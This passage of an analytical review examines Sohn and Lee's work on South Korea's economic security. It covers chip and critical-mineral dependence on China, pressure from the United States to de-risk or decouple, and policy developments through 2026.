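The last challenge is American pressure to decouple from China, which means cutting economic ties in some or all sectors. Sohn and Lee write that South Korea's economic statecraft focuses more on this pressure than on the country's vulnerability to China. They argue that China poses "no immediate security threat to South Korea" and that Seoul needs Beijing's influence over North Korea.

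Both premises are open to question. China had already punished South Korea for a decision about its own defence, which is a security problem even if no invasion is likely. Sohn and Lee report the belief that only China can change North Korea's behaviour, but they do not test it. If Beijing cannot or will not do so, South Korea has less reason to protect its relationship with China at the expense of its alliance with the United States.

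### Chips

South Korea sent 43.2 percent of its semiconductor exports to China in 2020. With Hong Kong included, the share was 61.5 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the United States. China also supplied 76.7 percent of the memory chips that South Korea imported, although South Korea is itself a leading producer of them.

Much of this trade takes place inside South Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix make components, materials and equipment at home, send them to their own factories in China for processing and bring products back. They also built factories there to be near their customers, since China accounts for over half of world demand for NAND flash, a type of chip that stores data. The trade figures therefore overstate how much South Korea relies on Chinese companies. But factories are much harder to move than orders, and both the US and Chinese governments can interfere with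 factories in China.

South Korea depends on other countries for chipmaking equipment. In 2020 it imported 39.3 percent of this equipment from Japan, 21.9 percent from the United States and 19.9 percent from Singapore. It needs China as a market and production base, but it cannot run its most advanced factories without equipment from the United States and its partners.

South Korea had already faced export restrictions from a friendly supplier, Japan. Sohn and Lee write that Japan removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations in June 2022, which tightened controls on three chip materials, but the date is wrong. Koo, in *Securitizing high-technology industries*, dates the white-list dispute to 2019–2023. Sohn and Lee also say that South Korea began promoting its chip industry in earnest after the restrictions, and the government announced its K-Semiconductor Strategy in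 May 2021, before the date they give. The error does not weaken their argument, and the episode even broadens it, because the dispute arose although both countries are democracies and American allies.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered subsidies for chip factories in the United States, but recipients could not expand the capacity of their existing factories in China by 10 percent or more. South Korea asked Washington to relax the limit because its companies wanted the subsidies without letting their Chinese factories fall behind.

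The K-Semiconductor Strategy offered tax credits, finance, training and protection against technology theft. Sohn and Lee want South Korea to stay ahead of China and remain useful to the United States and Japan, which makes research and skilled staff as important as new factories. They have reason to worry about Chinese competition. Average growth in South Korea's high-tech exports to Southeast Asia fell from 14.0 percent in 2011–18 to 3.8 percent in 2018–20, while average growth in China's rose from 10.1 to 15.2 percent. The second period is short and includes the start of the pandemic, so these figures alone do not prove a lasting decline.

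### Critical minerals

China's advantage in minerals comes more from refining than from mining. Congo mines 69 percent of the world's cobalt and Australia 52 percent of its lithium, but China refines 64.7 percent of the cobalt, 57.8 percent of the lithium and 87.1 percent of the rare earths. Buying ore from another country does little to reduce dependence on China if the ore is still refined there.

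In February 2023 the South Korean government chose ten strategic minerals, including lithium, nickel and cobalt. It aimed by 2030 to reduce dependence on certain countries to 50 percent and raise recycling to 20 percent. It also planned larger stockpiles, an early-warning system and cooperation with 30 countries. Sohn and Lee note that a new mine takes fifteen to twenty years to begin operating. Mines begun in 2023 would open too late to help meet the 2030 target, so the government has to rely on existing mines, new refineries outside China and recycling.

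### From de-risking to decoupling

De-risking means restricting only those ties with a country that are thought to endanger security. The United States and its allies adopted the term in 2023, and the US government said it wanted to restrict only "a narrow set of advanced technologies". Sohn and Lee saw the change as a concession to European and Asian governments that did not want a broader break with China.

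They warn that dual-use technology could undo this concession. The same kind of chip may go into a washing machine or a weapon. If a government restricts only chips designed for weapons, most trade can continue, but if it restricts every chip that might help an army, it may also have to restrict the machines that make them and the software used to design them. Each restriction seems reasonable by itself, but together they can cover much of modern manufacturing and turn de-risking into decoupling without any announced change of policy.

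Sohn and Lee propose that governments agree on which technologies and industries are critical to national security. They also propose that South Korea monitor its supply chains, keep and recruit skilled workers, and invest in research where it already has a lead. South Korea can do these things alone, but an international definition needs the consent of governments that benefit from a vague one.

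Existing trade law shows the difficulty. Article 21 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets countries restrict trade to protect their "essential security interests", and Koo describes how Japan invoked it in the white-list dispute. Japan and South Korea disagreed about what the article allowed. Sohn and Lee would need a narrower rule, with a way to settle disagreements, and they do not explain why the United States would accept that. They also suggest that South Korea reconsider whether it needs export controls of its own, which would give Seoul a reason to want some freedom to restrict trade too.

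Three years later, allied governments still had no common standard. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, observe that governments and think tanks now call everything from AI to ship batteries critical, and that a label applied to everything is useless. They propose examining each product in four stages:

- Map where companies make the product and where others use it.
- Ask whether a country in the supply chain has both the ability and the motive to exploit its position.
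- Ask whether any other supplier is weak enough for a hostile country to pressure or sabotage it.
- Estimate how well buyers and producers could adapt if supplies stopped.

This method would improve on Sohn and Lee's count of 1,850 goods because it distinguishes dangerous dependence from merely large dependence. But Bromley and his co-authors concede that even close allies may judge threats differently. South Korea and the United States could follow the same four stages and still disagree about China's motives.

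### The case for a closer technology alliance

Chung Min Lee (2024) argues in *Building a New U.S.-Korea Technology Alliance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a lasting technology alliance will become an increasingly critical part of U.S.-Korean cooperation. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, applies the idea to competition with China over AI. South Korea has advanced models, companies and research laboratories, as well as some control over inputs to the AI supply chain. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes broadening the military alliance to cover AI, chips and energy.

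Sohn's own views on AI are much harder to establish. The 2023 chapter mentions AI only once, alongside semiconductors as a dual-use technology. Searches in Korean and English found no statement by Sohn from 2024 to 2026 on economic security, technology rivalry or AI, but they did not reach the East Asia Institute's website, where one would most likely appear. These sources provide no basis for attributing any view on AI safety to him.

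The chapter's figures on equipment offer good support for a closer alliance. South Korean chip companies would lose a great deal of money without their Chinese customers, but they could still make chips for others. Without American and Japanese machines, they would eventually struggle to make advanced chips for anyone. If South Korea had to choose, access to the machines would matter more.

But Sohn and Lee, who also want South Korea to work with the United States, reasonably reply that interrupting trade with the Korean-owned factories in China would reduce the companies' research and investment as well as their sales. A sudden break could therefore weaken the technological lead that makes South Korea valuable as an ally. This argument is less persuasive against gradual change, which Sohn and Lee themselves support. They advise South Korea to find other chip-trading partners and reconsider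 expanding production in China.

According to the Perth USAsia Centre's *South Korea's economic security agenda and the influence of the private sector*, China's coercion in 2016–17 persuaded South Korean officials to reduce the risks of trade with China, but business support was limited at first. American sanctions on China, the pandemic and American subsidies later drove firms to shift towards the United States. South Korean companies seem to have kept the kind of freedom that Sohn found among licensed Japanese firms, responding more to American subsidies and sanctions than to their own government's advice.

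Seungjoo Lee (2024), in *High technology and economic statecraft*, identifies four parts of South Korea's "techno-economic statecraft": varied supply chains, greater self-sufficiency in advanced technology, government reforms to make supply chains more resilient, and industrial policy for advanced industries. Sohn and Lee discuss most of the same measures but emphasize international rules more. Seungjoo Lee's list has a practical advantage, because South Korea can start on all of it without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. However, self-sufficiency is expensive, and a country of South Korea's size cannot make every machine and material that its chip factories need.

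Kong (2026), in *Between Giants*, is closer to Sohn and Lee. He argues that middle powers still have a narrow path to independent action, which South Korea can follow by adjusting the American alliance, protecting itself from Chinese coercion and finding more partners. The Washington think tank ITIF disagrees, arguing in *Why Korea Must Learn the New Trump Trade Playbook* (2026) that "ambiguity is no longer neutral" and that Seoul should give more support to American policy on China. This is a serious objection if ITIF is right about Washington's attitude, because Sohn and Lee's approach depends on both powers tolerating some ambiguity.

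### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Sohn and Lee treated the United States mainly as a security ally that wanted South Korea to restrict trade with China. Donald Trump's second administration also put direct economic pressure on South Korea by imposing a 25 percent tariff, which the two governments agreed in July 2025 to cut to 15 percent. In return, South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the United States and $100 billion of energy purchases, according to KEI's *The Impact of Trump's Tariffs on U.S.-South Korea Economic Cooperation*.

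Japan and the European Union also received a 15 percent rate, but South Korea had more to lose, as Yang (2025) points out in *시험대에 선 한·미동맹과 실용외교*, an article on the strained alliance. Many South Korean goods had entered the United States duty-free under the trade agreement signed in 2007. Sohn and Koo had presented that agreement as a way to strengthen the alliance through trade, but it did not protect South Korea from US tariffs in 2025.

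The events of 2025 make Sohn and Lee's advice to diversify trade more useful, but it now applies to dependence on the United States as well as China. A company that moves production from China to the United States reduces its exposure to political risk in China but increases its exposure in the United States. The United States took more than 18.8 percent of South Korean exports in 2024, and The Korea Times (2025) called for less reliance on the American market and more trade with Europe, Southeast Asia, the Middle East and India.

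American chip rules also changed. In May 2025 a foreign ministry research centre reported in its *경제안보 Review* that the United States had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to many countries. In September the same review reported that the United States was cancelling "validated end-user" authorisations in China, which had let approved factories, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, receive controlled American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. The companies now needed new permission to keep their factories supplied. Licensing, the subject of Sohn's first book, had become a way for the United States to influence South Korean investment in China.

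Both changes support Sohn and Lee's complaint that definitions of security are unpredictable. They also make an agreed international definition look less likely, because Washington was still changing the rules on its own. CSIS's *U.S.-ROK Negotiations* similarly warns that pressure to decouple and follow export controls, without prior consultation, undermines the economic relationship.

Cooperation on technology continued nevertheless. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that the two governments announced a Technology Prosperity Deal in October 2025 and that South Korea belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. It adds that the creation of new joint institutions has slowed under Trump. In August 2026, *Can America and South Korea strengthen ties amid economic frictions* (Yeo, Heerman and Foreman) described the alliance as strategically strong,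 with most of its disputes over economic matters. South Korea therefore moved closer to the United States on technology while disagreeing with it over trade, a combination not predicted in the 2023 chapter.

China's policies support the chapter's concern about minerals. The foreign ministry centre's reviews for 2025 cover Chinese controls on rare-earth exports, limits on exports of battery technology and new rules on the total volume of rare earths that companies may mine and refine. China also stopped publishing its targets for that volume. An early-warning system works less well if the main producer doesn't disclose its plans, and the limits on technology could make it harder to build a battery industry independent of China.

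Relations between the United States and China calmed somewhat in 2026. Wei (2026), in *Why US-China trade matters*, reports that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September produced no major new agreement but extended the trade truce. The truce gives South Korea time to find other suppliers, though it may also make companies less willing to pay for them.

South Korea has acted on much of Sohn and Lee's domestic advice. It passed a law to support supply-chain stability in late 2023 and announced a $23.25 billion package for the chip industry in April 2025. Before that package, Lee Jae-min had called the country's support programmes too small, too slow and too complicated in *South Korea strolls as others sprint in tech race* (2025). He argued that technological advantage matters most in the contest between the United States and China, a view close to Sohn and Lee's case for research and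 skilled workers.

Cho (2026) proposes a more ambitious goal for South Korea in *US vs. China, Round Two*, published by a South Korean industrial research institute. The country would combine its technology, production capacity, technical standards and factory data to help design other countries' technology systems instead of only supplying their parts. If this succeeded, South Korea would be harder for foreign governments to replace and would have more say over the rules that Sohn and Lee want those governments to agree on.
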